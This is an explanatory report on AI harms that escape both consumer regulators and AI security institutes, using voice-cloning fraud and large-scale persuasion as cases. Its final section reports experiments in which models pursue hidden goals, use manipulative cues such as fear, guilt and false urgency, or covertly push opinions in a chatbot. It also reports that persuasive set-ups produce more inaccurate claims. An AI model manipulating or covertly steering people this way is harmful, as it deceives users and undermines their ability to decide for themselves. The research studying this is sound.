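# AI harms that fall between consumer regulators and security institutes

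## What consumer regulators and security institutes were set up to do

Many countries divide public oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) between two kinds of body. Consumer regulators, such as the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the UK Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), enforce the law against unfair, misleading or unsafe trading. Security institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, are government bodies that test advanced AI models for serious risks, including help with cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons. Some harms fit neither body's role well, such as fraud that uses AI tools and the use of AI to persuade or manipulate large numbers of people.

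### One phone call and four parties

A 67-year-old man in Kolkata answered a call from someone who sounded like Ajoy, a man he knew. The caller said a relative was in a private hospital and urgently needed money. In less than an hour, the man had transferred 95,990 rupees (roughly 1,000 US dollars). He then contacted the real Ajoy, who had not called him. *When your voice is no longer proof* (Seth, 2026) told Indian newspaper readers this story as a warning about voice cloning, the use of AI to copy a person's speech.

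Who should act in a case like this depends on which party is considered. The caller committed a crime and is a matter for the police, if they can find the person.

The firm whose software made the voice is harder to place, because it only supplies a product that someone else uses to commit fraud. Consumer Reports, a US consumer organisation, assessed products from six companies in *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* and found that four had failed to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning. In July, the Consumer Federation of America (2026), an association of consumer groups, asked the FTC and the state attorneys general to investigate one of the six, Speechify. Its complaint alleges that users can clone a voice from seconds of audio and need to do little more than tick a box to confirm the speaker's consent.

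Unlike the Kolkata fraud, which needed no advertising, many investment frauds start with a video on a social network. In the Surrey Police and Crime Commissioner's *PCC urges public to Question EVERYTHING after Surrey victim loses £20,000*, a retired engineer lost £20,000 of his life savings after seeing a Facebook video of the television presenter Martin Lewis promoting an investment scheme. The video was a deepfake, an AI-made imitation. *How crypto investment scammers peddle celebrity deepfakes online with ease*, by the UK consumer group Which?, describes a former police officer from Belfast who lost £2,350 after seeing deepfake adverts on Facebook. Meta, which owns Facebook, removed the adverts and told Which? that it does not allow fraudulent activity.

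Yet another company may have developed the AI model on which the app is built. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) sorts everyone involved in AI into seven stages, from chip manufacturers to end users. Under this scheme, the Kolkata caller is an end user, the cloning firm an application deployer and Facebook an enabling platform. Curl and Rozenshtein advise lawmakers to work out which actor is best placed to prevent the harm, and warn that measures aimed further upstream, towards the model and the chips, are blunter.

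That advice depends on someone being able to reconstruct the chain. WFLA's *Hillsborough woman conned out of $15K after AI clones daughter's voice* (2025), a local news report from Florida, describes a woman who paid supposed bond money after a call that appeared to come from her daughter's number, with a young woman sobbing on the line. The AI Incident Database, a public register of harms involving AI, lists the voice as only "purportedly" cloned. Investigators have to establish that software made a voice before they can ask whose software it was.

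### Consumer regulators

Consumer regulators usually begin their work after people have already lost something. The FTC collects reports from the public. According to FTC figures cited by the Consumer Federation of America, people reported losing $3.5 billion to impersonation scams in 2025, up from little more than a third of that in 2020. Those figures include scams with and without AI. Victims can describe the story they were told and the voice they heard, but they rarely know anything about the software.

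A consumer regulator asks whether a trader misled or injured the people it dealt with. In August 2026, for example, the FTC (2026) finalised orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay a total of $930,000. The FTC had accused them of deceiving customers about "Active Listening", a marketing service that supposedly ran on AI. The firms had sold something they could not provide, and no model test would have helped. In October the FTC (2026) persuaded a federal court to temporarily halt the operator of a service for victims of sextortion (blackmail over intimate images). According to the FTC, the operator misled victims into believing it would identify the criminals and end the attacks.

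In both cases the defendant had allegedly deceived its own customers. The voice-cloning firm may not have deceived its customers, and the Kolkata victim never bought anything from it. This is why the complaint against Speechify relies on unfairness as well as deception, both of which Section 5(a) of the FTC Act prohibits. Under the complaint's theory, releasing a cloning tool with almost no safeguards is itself an unfair practice because the resulting fraud was foreseeable. Consumer Reports says, more cautiously, that products with minimal safeguards "may" break existing consumer law.

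Consumer regulators' remedies mostly come after the harm. A regulator can seek money or order a firm to change its conduct, and a court order can stop a scheme while the case continues, which protects later customers more than earlier ones. Some regulators can also write rules in advance. In Consumer Reports' *More than 75,000 consumers urge FTC to crack down*, the organisation asked the FTC to restart work on a rule against impersonating individuals. The need for this request suggests that the system relies heavily on case-by-case enforcement.

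Consumer law covers more than small firms and their adverts. In *Attorney General Mayes Announces Lawsuit against OpenAI for Deceiving Arizonans*, the Arizona Attorney General accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about ChatGPT's safety. A model developer can therefore face a consumer case about safety, which might seem to be a matter for the security institutes, as long as the case concerns what the developer told people.

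### Security institutes

A security institute starts from the model, whether or not anyone has yet come to harm. Its main tool is the evaluation, a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. In the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), ministers gave the new body the mission of minimising "surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI, and set out four areas for its early tests:

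- dual-use capabilities, meaning skills that criminals or hostile states could turn to harm
- effects on society
- the strength of a system's own safeguards
- loss of human control over AI

The paper listed persuasion under two of these. The dual-use list included human persuasion and large-scale disinformation, along with cybercrime and weapons. The list of effects on society included "manipulation and persuasion", along with privacy harms and bias. The subject was therefore within the institute's remit from the beginning, though the paper did not define "manipulation" or "persuasion".

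The AI Safety Institute planned to assess models before and after their release but had no authority over release decisions. According to its founding paper, the institute "is not a regulator", would not be responsible for those decisions and would never certify a system as safe. It would share its findings with policymakers, regulators, companies and the public, who could choose whether to act on them.

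Its access to models rests on the same footing. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) describes the British arrangement as purely voluntary, with access depending on the cooperation of AI companies and no legal obligation behind it. The American counterpart also works through voluntary agreements with developers, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*, the web page of the standards agency that houses it. (Since September 2026 "Super Intelligence" has been the US administration's official name for all AI, whatever its capability.)

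These features were common among the founding institutes. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, a 2024 brief by Araujo, Fort and Guest for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, covers the Japanese, British and American institutes. All three were technical government bodies with a clear task in the safety of advanced AI, no general responsibility for AI in their countries and no regulatory powers. The main exception is the European Union, whose AI Office combines technical work with powers to enforce the law. The brief also records criticisms that the institutes specialise too narrowly, that they may duplicate the work of existing standards bodies, and that their closeness to industry could affect their impartiality. The last criticism is closely related to voluntary access, because an institute that needs companies' permission to test their models has some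 reason to stay on good terms with them.

The institutes date from November 2023, when the UK hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park and both the UK and the US announced theirs. A year later, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) began work with ten members, which jointly described themselves as "technical organisations". In February 2025 the UK institute became the AI Security Institute. The US government replaced its own institute later that year, and in December the network also dropped "Safety" from its name.

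People read these changes differently. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the network's new name to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. *Position* (2026) treats the renamings as a drift away from testing for catastrophic risk before release, but accepts that each had its own cause. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* objects instead that the British name change took the concerns of civil society out of the institute's scope.

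That account looks too strong, at least for persuasion. The institute's 2026 publications include work under the heading "Human Influence". In June the institute, which still goes by AISI, released RealityTest under that heading. The benchmark tests whether AI systems disclose what they are when asked, in five languages and in both text and speech. Its results are relevant to any phone call in which a machine might pass for a person. The institute can publish them but has no power to make a company respond.

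### The other bodies with a share

Consumer regulators and security institutes share responsibility for AI harms with other authorities, several of which have jurisdiction over a fraud such as the Kolkata call.

The money moves through banks, which financial regulators oversee. In India, Seth reports, the Indian Cyber Crime Coordination Centre is also strengthening its systems for spotting suspicious accounts and stopping fraudulent transfers. The call moves through a phone network, which is the communications regulator's responsibility. In the California Department of Justice's *The Battle Continues* (2026), California's attorney general and a coalition of 48 attorneys general urge the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to improve its Robocall Mitigation Database, part of its defence against illegal automated calls. Attorneys general can bring their own cases, but they had to petition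 the FCC to improve the database.

Voice recordings are often personal data, so data-protection authorities have a role. Local trading officers also have an interest. Friends Against Scams, a British campaign, passes on reports from the National Trading Standards Scams Team that some fraudsters make friendly "survey" calls to record people's voices and that others use cloned voices to fake a victim's agreement to payments. If the cloned voice belongs to a candidate for office, election law may apply. By Curl and Rozenshtein's count, more than half of US states have passed laws that ban deceptive AI-made campaign media or require a disclaimer on it, although federal courts have blocked Hawaii's and California's on free-speech grounds.

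The European Union sends different problems with the same AI system to different bodies. According to *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025), breaches of the AI Act go to the AI Office, breaches of the law on online platforms to national Digital Services Coordinators, data-protection breaches to data-protection authorities, and intellectual-property disputes to national courts. One event can involve all four, and the person reporting it may not know where to start.

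### Persuasion, manipulation and the meaning of a gap

Persuasion means changing what someone believes or does through communication. It includes fair argument and honest appeals, such as a hospital charity asking for money. Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or exploiting their weaknesses, as the Kolkata caller did by using someone else's voice and inventing an emergency.

Fraud infrastructure is the set of tools and services that many fraudsters share, such as voice cloning, fake websites, targeted adverts, phone numbers and accounts for moving money. Looking at fraud this way shifts the focus to suppliers, because a better safeguard at one supplier might hamper many frauds, while a conviction removes one caller.

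"Gap" and "overlap" both describe mandates. A mandate is the set of tasks and powers that a law or a minister gives a body, along with anything it must leave alone. A gap is a harm that no body has both the duty and the power to deal with. An overlap is a harm that two or more bodies may deal with, so each can leave it to another. The GAO, the US Congress's audit office, uses "overlap" more broadly, for agencies or programmes with similar goals, activities or beneficiaries, and focuses mainly on how well they deliver services. The legal scholar Buzbee argued in 2003 that when many regulators could act on a problem and none has the lead, all of them may neglect it. If so, an overlap can leave a victim no better off than a gap.

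People disagree about whether AI harms such as cloned-voice fraud fall into a gap at all, largely because they disagree about whether an agency must have both the duty and the power to act for a harm to count as covered. The FTC may well have the power to pursue a voice-cloning firm, but it chooses which complaints to take up. The UK institute had persuasion on its list of things to test but had no means of acting on the results. Someone who thinks legal power is enough will see weak enforcement rather than a gap.

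*AI and Consumer Rights in India* (2026), a working paper from the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, comes close to that view. It judges India's consumer protection law broadly adequate for AI cases and suggests that none have reached the courts because enforcement agencies lack technical capacity and consumers lack awareness. However, this judgement holds only "insofar as these systems are consumer-facing", and the Kolkata victim never used the system that deceived him.

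*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) provides evidence of a wider gap. It compares federal AI documents with experts' ratings of how exposed each part of the economy is. Experts rated information, finance, health care and national security as far more vulnerable to multiple risks than other sectors, and federal guidance appeared to lag behind that need. Cloned-voice fraud affects at least information and finance. But the comparison uses documents specifically about AI, so it may leave out broad older laws that also apply, such as Section 5(a) of the FTC Act. The complaint against Speechify invokes that section alongside state consumer-protection and forgery laws.

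## How a harm gets lost between two mandates

A law can cover a harm without anyone acting on it. Even if Section 5(a) of the FTC Act reaches voice-cloning firms, FTC staff must still judge the harm serious, find someone they can act against, gather proof and choose a remedy worth the effort. A case can fail at any of these steps, and the step can differ between the bodies that consider it.

### Five questions

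Whether a body acts on a harm depends on the answers to five questions. No statute lists them, and officials may settle several in one meeting. But the order matters, because after one "no", usually nobody asks the next question.

| Question | What goes in | What comes out | How the case drops out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the subject within the mandate? | A description of the harm, and the law or ministerial remit | "Ours", "not ours" or "shared" | The description fits another body better, or fits none |
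| Is the harm severe enough? | Loss per person, number of people, whether anyone can undo the damage | A place in the queue | The case never reaches the front |
| Can the body reach the responsible party? | Names, locations and roles of the people and firms involved | Someone to question, test or sue | The party is anonymous, abroad or a kind of firm the body does not deal with |
| Can the body see the evidence? | Complaints, company records, test results | A finding that would stand up to challenge | Other organisations hold the missing pieces |
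| Does it have a power that would help? | The available powers, and a guess at how the party would respond | An order, a publication, or a referral (the formal passing of the case to another body) | The only available step would change nothing |

A sequence of questions can be strict even if each question is fairly lenient. Suppose, for illustration, that a deserving case has an 80% chance of a "yes" at each of five questions, and that the answers do not affect each other. Its chance of five in a row is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. If a second body runs the same sequence independently, the chance that at least one of them acts rises to about 55%. Real bodies are not independent, because a harm that is diffuse and hard to prove is difficult for both of them for the same reasons. The second body therefore probably raises the chance by less than this calculation suggests.

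### An invented case

In this invented case, a company sells a voice-cloning service online, and 500 of its customers are criminals. Each of them defrauds 20 people a week, taking £400 from each, for a total of 10,000 victims and £4 million a week, or £208 million a year. The company itself lies to nobody. It asks customers to tick a box confirming the speaker's consent, but doesn't check. A consumer regulator or a security institute might act.

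Harm from a cloned voice on the phone probably falls within the consumer regulator's subject matter, but only on the unfairness argument made against Speechify, which is harder to win than a false-advertising case. Whether it falls within the security institute's subject matter depends on how someone words the problem. "Manipulation" was on the British institute's founding list, while "fraud" sounds like a police matter. Curl and Rozenshtein sort AI harms into misinformation, bias, privacy, economic harm, security threats and psychological harm, and note that one practice can fit several categories. A cloned voice on the phone could plausibly count as misinformation, a privacy harm or a security threat, and each label points to a different office.

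How severe a harm appears depends on whether losses are counted by victim, criminal or company. The consumer regulator receives complaints about losses of £400. A police officer investigating one of the criminals would find takings of £8,000 a week. Only someone looking at the company would arrive at £4 million, and they would first have to trace 10,000 frauds to one piece of software. That tracing is part of the evidence question, two steps later, so the regulator ranks the case before anyone has established how large it is.

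The institute prioritises cases by the kind of harm, such as weapons or cyberattacks, so more £400 frauds would not move the case up its list, however large the total loss.

Some written rules for AI incidents have a similar gap. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examines rules for general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many different tasks, in places that host none of the leading developers. It describes earlier work by Gomez and colleagues, who compared California's law on frontier AI with the EU's AI Act and found that neither has a mechanism for adding up related incidents that each fall below the reporting threshold, or for escalating a case because the harm would be irreversible. Schwab and colleagues found the same omissions across the jurisdictions they studied. These rules target serious incidents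 involving powerful models and might never apply to a small voice-cloning firm. Even if they did, a threshold applied to each incident separately would miss all 10,000 weekly frauds.

Neither body can easily reach the 500 criminals, who give false names and are a matter for the police. The company is a better target for the consumer regulator if it has staff or money in the country, but an order may achieve little if it operates from abroad with neither. A small voice-cloning firm has probably never signed a testing agreement with the institute. It may also have built its product on a freely downloadable model, which the original developer cannot withdraw.

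The company's place in the supply chain should make it easier to regulate than the model's developer. According to Schwab and colleagues, binding duties in the places they mapped fall mainly on firms that deploy, buy or host AI, and the regulators who enforce those duties already supervised the firms for other reasons. A bank or a phone company has such a supervisor, but a seller of voice software may have only the general consumer regulator.

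The victim's bank has a record of the payment, and the phone company has a record of the connection. The cloning company has the most useful evidence, its customer accounts and the voice samples customers uploaded, but little commercial reason to examine it. Suppose one victim in ten complains to the consumer regulator (another invented figure). The regulator then receives 1,000 complaints a week, an average of two for each criminal, and hardly any complainant can name the software.

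The institute could provide some of the missing evidence by subscribing to the service and checking whether it will copy a voice without proof of consent. The result would show how weak the safeguard is but not how many customers exploit it. Together with the complaints, it might support a decent case, but someone in one body would first have to know that the other had useful evidence.

Research on other AI failures also suggests that the firm with the records seldom raises the alarm. Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, studied 480 cases from the AI Incident Database and found that organisations' internal monitoring had detected only 24. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators or legal proceedings had brought the other 456 to light. The sample leaves out scams and impersonation, so the finding applies to cloned voices only by analogy.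 It also probably understates internal detection, since faults that companies find and fix quietly don't appear in a public database.

The two bodies differ most in their powers. The consumer regulator could ask a court to make the company check consent properly, but this would help less the more rival services have no checks, because the 500 criminals can change supplier in an afternoon. The institute could only publish its test result or send it to the regulator. Schwab and colleagues found that governments had set up almost every evaluation body in their sample without power to act on its findings. Prohibitions in the same places address what someone does with a system nearly four times as often as what the system can do, so a test that exposes a weak safeguard would rarely show a breach of the law by itself.

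The institute would drop this case when it assessed severity, and even if it didn't, it would lack the reach and power to pursue it. The consumer regulator never clearly rejects the case, but it puts others first because the legal argument is strained, the losses look small and the evidence is thin. No official decides not to help the 10,000 victims, so there is no decision for anyone to challenge.

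### Gap, overlap and neglect

A gap, an overlap and neglect of a secondary task all look the same to a victim. One way to tell them apart is to ask officials in every relevant body whose job the problem is. In a gap, they all correctly say it is not theirs. In an overlap, several admit that they could act. In a case of neglect, officials in one body accept that the problem is theirs but have ranked it below everything else.

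The invented voice-cloning case would be a gap if the law on unfair trading did not cover suppliers, or if the company were beyond the regulator's reach. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* reports that gaps in US federal documents on AI tend to involve harms that are complex, indirect or cumulative, and those where responsibility is unclear. The voice-cloning case has all of these features. The paper also suggests, as a possible explanation and not a finding, that coverage is thin because officials concentrate on avoiding overlaps.

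The police, the financial regulator, the communications regulator and the data-protection authority could each act on the invented frauds too, so their mandates overlap. Buzbee uses the term "regulatory commons" to explain why they might all hold back. The name refers to a shared pasture, which herders overgraze because each takes the benefit while all bear the cost. In Buzbee's theory the shared resource is the opportunity to regulate, and officials use too little of it. They are unlikely to be blamed for a problem that existed before them, and they can claim little credit for tackling one that everyone shares. They also cannot control other regulators, whose action or inaction may spoil whatever they attempt.

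Suppose that, in the invented case, the consumer regulator spends a year forcing the company to check consent, while banks keep letting the payments through. The criminals switch to another cloning service, and total losses hardly change. The regulator's staff could foresee that a year's work would achieve so little, so they may never start.

The theory has two limits here. First, a regulatory commons needs several bodies with the power to act, and a security institute without such power is not one of them. Between the institute and the consumer regulator alone, the problem is a gap or neglect. Second, agencies can also have incentives to step in. Buzbee sets his account beside well-known theories that predict too much regulation, some of which assume that officials compete for territory and credit. Four agencies might well pursue a cloned-voice fraud against a celebrity. Buzbee's account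 is more convincing for harms like the invented one, where one household at a time loses £400.

*Too Many Things to Do* (Biber 2009) offers the closest theory of neglect. Biber, a US law professor, treats an agency as an agent working for a principal, chiefly Congress, which sets the agency several goals and rewards it for the results Congress can see. The agency will tend to fall short on a goal when progress towards it is hard to measure and work on it interferes with another goal that is easier to measure. Biber argues that this happens even without laziness or industry influence, and even when the agency wants exactly what Congress wants.

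Biber's main example is the US Forest Service. A 1960 law required it to manage the national forests for recreation, grazing, timber, water and wildlife. Timber was easy to count, and managers judged field staff by whether they met their quotas. Most of the professionals the service hired were foresters, whose training centred on timber. The other goals gained ground only years later, mostly in the late 1980s and 1990s, partly because the service had by then recruited people from other professions.

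A consumer regulator's closed cases and refunds are easy to count, like timber, but nobody can count the frauds that better consent checks would have prevented. A long case against a supplier also takes staff away from several quick ones. Both of Biber's conditions therefore hold for the regulator, and they hold for a security institute too. Its staff can verify by the end of the day whether a model can break into a test computer, but the model's effect on what thousands of people believe over months is much harder to measure. The institute has few specialists, so it has to choose between the two kinds of test.

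Biber considers an objection to his theory, that the Forest Service may have been doing what Congress really wanted, since the committees that set its budget kept pressing for more timber. He replies that Congress is often openly dissatisfied with how agencies balance their goals, and that part of the Forest Service's bias came from inside the agency. The same objection applies to security institutes. If ministers want an institute to put weapons and cyberattacks first, it is following its mandate when it gives persuasion low priority, and critics' disagreement is with the ministers. The British institute still publishes on human influence, which is consistent with the theory, since it predicts that persuasion will rank low, not that an institute will abandon it.

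Freeman and Rossi (2012), in *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space*, object to lumping all such arrangements together as "redundancy". They distinguish four ways in which Congress divides work among agencies:

- It may give the same job to more than one agency, as with the FTC and the Department of Justice in competition law.
- It may give related jobs to different agencies. In food safety, one is responsible for meat and poultry and another for most other food.
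- Agencies with different missions may have to cooperate on a task, such as policing a border that runs through protected land.
- Several agencies may each have to approve a project, such as a power line, so that any one of them can block it.

The invented frauds look most like food safety because responsibility is divided. One authority oversees banks, another phone networks and another traders, and none is responsible for the fraud from end to end. Freeman and Rossi warn that systemic risks can get worse when authority is badly fragmented and no agency is responsible for the whole problem. They also explain why lawmakers seldom fix this. When agencies share responsibility, a member of Congress can claim credit for popular decisions and blame unpopular ones on an agency that other members oversee. Some of the fragmentation is accidental, the result of many laws passed over many years.

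Their remedy is coordination, and they list plugging gaps among its benefits. Coordination works when the necessary powers exist but are split between agencies. The agencies in their article mostly have legal authority from Congress, whereas a security institute can often act only with a developer's permission. If neither the consumer regulator nor the institute has power over the cloning company, coordinating will not give it to them.

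### The case for keeping the bodies separate

There are good reasons not to give both jobs to a single body, and the theory of neglect supplies one of them. Biber reports that the solution economists and political scientists propose most often is to split conflicting goals between agencies. In 1974 Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted nuclear power and policed its safety, and gave safety regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A body with one mission can attract specialists who care about it, and a goal that is hard to measure does better as the main purpose of one body than as an afterthought in another.

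Model testing benefits from specialisation. Experts in biological weapons would have few colleagues and few chances of promotion inside a consumer regulator. Biber describes how, after a 1970 law made US agencies study the environmental effects of their projects, many hired environmental staff, some of whom ended up in units with little influence over decisions. The same could happen to a small team studying persuasion inside an institute devoted to weapons and cyberattacks. Biber's reasoning strongly supports having a specialised security institute, but gives little support for expecting it to do everything else too.

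A narrow remit may also protect an institute's access to models. Developers that share unreleased systems would have reason to hold material back if the testers could fine them, or had to send all their findings to a regulator that could. It is unclear how much they would withhold, and this concern no longer holds where the law requires access. The argument is also in tension with the criticism that institutes are too close to industry.

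Political independence is a separate concern, especially for work on persuasion. Curl and Rozenshtein point out that "false" and "misleading" are hard to define objectively and apolitically. An institute that had to rule on which messages were misleading would soon be judging political speech, and the next government might treat it as an opponent. Institutes can avoid most of that trouble by measuring how persuasive a model is and leaving judgements about particular messages to courts and regulators. The case for a narrow remit therefore counts more against giving institutes a policing role than against letting them test for persuasion.

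The remaining argument is that overlap provides a backstop. Freeman and Rossi give the example of an offshore drilling rig, where a Coast Guard inspection may still find a fault if the drilling agency fails to enforce its safety standards. The backstop works because both agencies inspect the same rig, but only if one of them can act on what it finds. In the voice-cloning case, the institute looks at models and the consumer regulator looks at traders, so neither is well placed to notice what the other has missed.

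Mumtaz and colleagues conclude from 480 incidents that having several sets of rules does not provide a safety net by default. They checked the incidents against the EU's AI Act, its data-protection law and a voluntary US framework for managing AI risk, and flagged 47 as failing under two or more. This is weak evidence for their conclusion. They coded the incidents with an automated search for tell-tale words in the reports, which can show whether a company's compliance left a public trace but not whether one regulator stepped in where another had failed. The incidents also go back to 2020, four years before the EU adopted the AI Act. As Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge, a low count of double failures could also mean that the three sets of rules catch different things.

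Merging the bodies would not necessarily solve the problem, because consolidation can turn a dispute between agencies into a dispute inside one, as Freeman and Rossi argue. The US Department of Homeland Security absorbed functions from more than forty agencies after the attacks of September 2001, yet disputes over who handled drug trafficking continued. Biber sees a similar limit to splitting agencies, since separate ones for logging, mining and grazing on the same land would need another agency to settle their conflicts, and that agency would inherit the original problem.

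Both warnings suggest looking at how far the tasks depend on each other. A security institute can test whether a model helps to make a weapon without consumer lawyers, and a regulator can usually bring a case against a dishonest trader without a laboratory. In the voice-cloning case, however, the regulator needs the institute's test to show that the safeguards are weak, and the institute needs the regulator's complaints to know which service to test.

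## Persuasion and manipulation at scale

When a chatbot shifts the opinions of many people, most of them will never know it happened, whereas victims of a cloned-voice fraud know they have lost money. Whether the chatbot has harmed anyone depends partly on how it changed their minds, since some will have heard a good argument.

### Rational persuasion and manipulation

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) divides persuasion into two forms. Rational persuasion gives people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to weaken a person's ability to decide for themselves. Deception is one type of manipulation, but a message can manipulate without containing anything false, as may happen when someone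 plays on a friend's guilt to get a favour.

Manipulation and rational persuasion also differ in the harm they can do. El-Sayed and colleagues argue that manipulation always does some "process harm", because it damages a person's ability to make up their own mind even if the resulting decision is good. "Outcome harm" comes from the decision itself, and rational persuasion can cause it too. In their example, an AI system uses good arguments to talk someone into a healthier diet, and the person then develops an eating disorder. They list eight types of harm: economic, physical, environmental, psychological, sociocultural, political, privacy and autonomy. Consumer regulators mostly deal with economic harm, and data-protection authorities with privacy, but no body is clearly responsible for political harm or harm to autonomy.

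They also trace AI persuasion to six mechanisms, each linked to features of a model that a developer could test for or change:

- trust and rapport, for example through flattery or agreeing with whatever the user thinks
- seeming human, by saying "I" or simulating feelings
- personalisation, by remembering the user and adapting to their views or personality
- deception and lack of transparency, such as claiming false expertise
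- openly manipulative strategies, such as fearmongering, threats and social pressure
- changing how choices appear, for example by setting a default or adding a decoy option

Several of these are harmless in themselves. For example, a sound argument for taking a break from work is better if it takes account of the listener's history of burnout. El-Sayed and colleagues concede that the two forms are hard to separate in practice. A fitness coach may cite good evidence for exercise and shame the client's body in the same session, and a regulator would have to decide how to judge the conversation as a whole.

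### What the experiments found

Some of the largest experiments on AI persuasion come from researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute and their academic collaborators. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues recruited 76,977 British adults to discuss political issues (707 in total) with one of 19 AI models. Each person rated their agreement with a policy statement from 0 to 100, chatted with a model instructed to change their mind, and then rated the statement again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

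On average, the combinations of model, training and instructions moved people 9.4 points further than a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The most persuasive combination would move people an estimated 15.9 points, or 26.5 points if they had started out opposed. A month after talking to GPT-4o, one of the models, people still showed 36% to 42% of the original effect.

The models persuaded mainly by supplying information. Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than telling it to be as persuasive as possible, while personalisation added less than half a point. Additional training for persuasion raised the persuasive effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to about 9, level with a version of GPT-4o. This is a problem for security institutes that concentrate on the most advanced models, because someone with modest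 resources could build a highly persuasive model that no institute has tested.

Fact-checks rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate, but the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. In the most persuasive set-ups, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. The falsehoods themselves did not seem to convince people, since instructing one model to invent information made it no more persuasive. This kind of persuasion is hard to classify because it looks like an appeal to evidence, but a good deal of the evidence is wrong.

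The same group then compared AI with skilled human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). The humans included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, who had paid time to research the issues and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. The AI models still beat them by 4.6 points. The advantage disappeared when the AI had to write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, which suggests that it came from the volume of claims a model can produce. Whether listeners thought a partner had lied bore almost no relation to how much of what the partner told them was inaccurate.

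In a follow-up with the participants five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to tell apart from zero. In a separate test, AI raised far more money for Save the Children than professional fundraisers did, but neither had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

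An AI model's effect on people's opinions does not necessarily predict its effect on their actions. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked people to sign real petitions with their own names and email addresses. In the larger of two studies, a conversation with an AI model raised the signing rate by 19.7 percentage points. The versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. The AI changed opinions mainly among people who did not already support the cause, while the additional signatures came mainly from existing supporters. An evaluation that measures only opinions could therefore miss a model that is very good at getting supporters to act.

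People's choice of candidate is harder to influence. *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, an article from the US think tank AEI, describes an experiment in which a chatbot favouring Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale after about six minutes. That was roughly four times the average effect of the political adverts researchers tested in 2016 and 2020. David Rand, who co-wrote the study, told Scientific American that this was "not a huge effect" but was substantially larger than a campaign advert's. The chatbots moved people more in Canada and Poland.

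Studies disagree about whether conversation makes AI more persuasive. *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion* (Petrova, 2026) reports research in which tailored messages and deep conversations with a bot worked no better than one basic argument. The 2025 British experiments found conversations 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message. Both sets of results suggest that tailoring adds little, which weakens the common fear that a machine could find the perfect argument for each voter.

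Most of this work measures persuasion in general. Google DeepMind tested manipulation more directly in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), using its own model, Gemini 3 Pro. The study involved 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India and covered public policy, investment and health. The researchers gave every version of the model a hidden goal, such as steering people towards a riskier fund. They told some versions to use manipulative cues, including appeals to fear or guilt and false urgency, and gave others only the goal and an instruction not to deceive. A comparison group read one-sided information cards instead of talking to the model.

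In the policy conversations, models instructed to manipulate used at least one manipulative cue in 30.3% of their replies, compared with 8.8% for the others. Yet the two versions often changed people's beliefs and behaviour to a similar extent, and appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less belief change. The AI was most effective on investments and least effective on health, and people in India responded differently from those in the UK and the US. A security institute that counted manipulative phrases in one setting would therefore learn little about how many people the model could influence in another. The count would still matter for process harm, which does not depend on whether the manipulation succeeds.

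### Persuasion in ordinary use

All these experiments guaranteed a persuasive conversation, but outside an experiment, people have to start one or at least stay in it. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*) tested what happens when a company quietly tells its chatbot to push an opinion.

Researchers built a working chatbot and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it for four weeks. They then randomly assigned 3,160 people to different versions for another eight weeks. One version argued against the user's existing view of universal basic income (a regular payment from the state to everyone) whenever there was a natural opening in the conversation. Everyone else used an ordinary chatbot, and some of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation about the policy at the end.

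Eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, a very small amount. A single open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. Velez and colleagues estimate that if the policy had been on a ballot, stealth persuasion would have changed the vote by 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21.

Part of the explanation is that the chatbot had few opportunities to persuade. It brought up basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never saw it mentioned. This happened even though the researchers had chosen a subject that touches on jobs and money, paid people to chat at least ten times a week, and later added economic news and suggested questions to the home page. But users who had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as others did not change their views any more, so a passing remark in a chat about something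 else is probably a weak way to persuade people.

Users also rated the stealth version as more biased than the ordinary one and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it, which gives a company a commercial reason to hold back. The experiment does not rule out stronger effects. Velez and colleagues only changed the chatbot's instructions and deliberately kept them mild, whereas a determined company could train a model to persuade.

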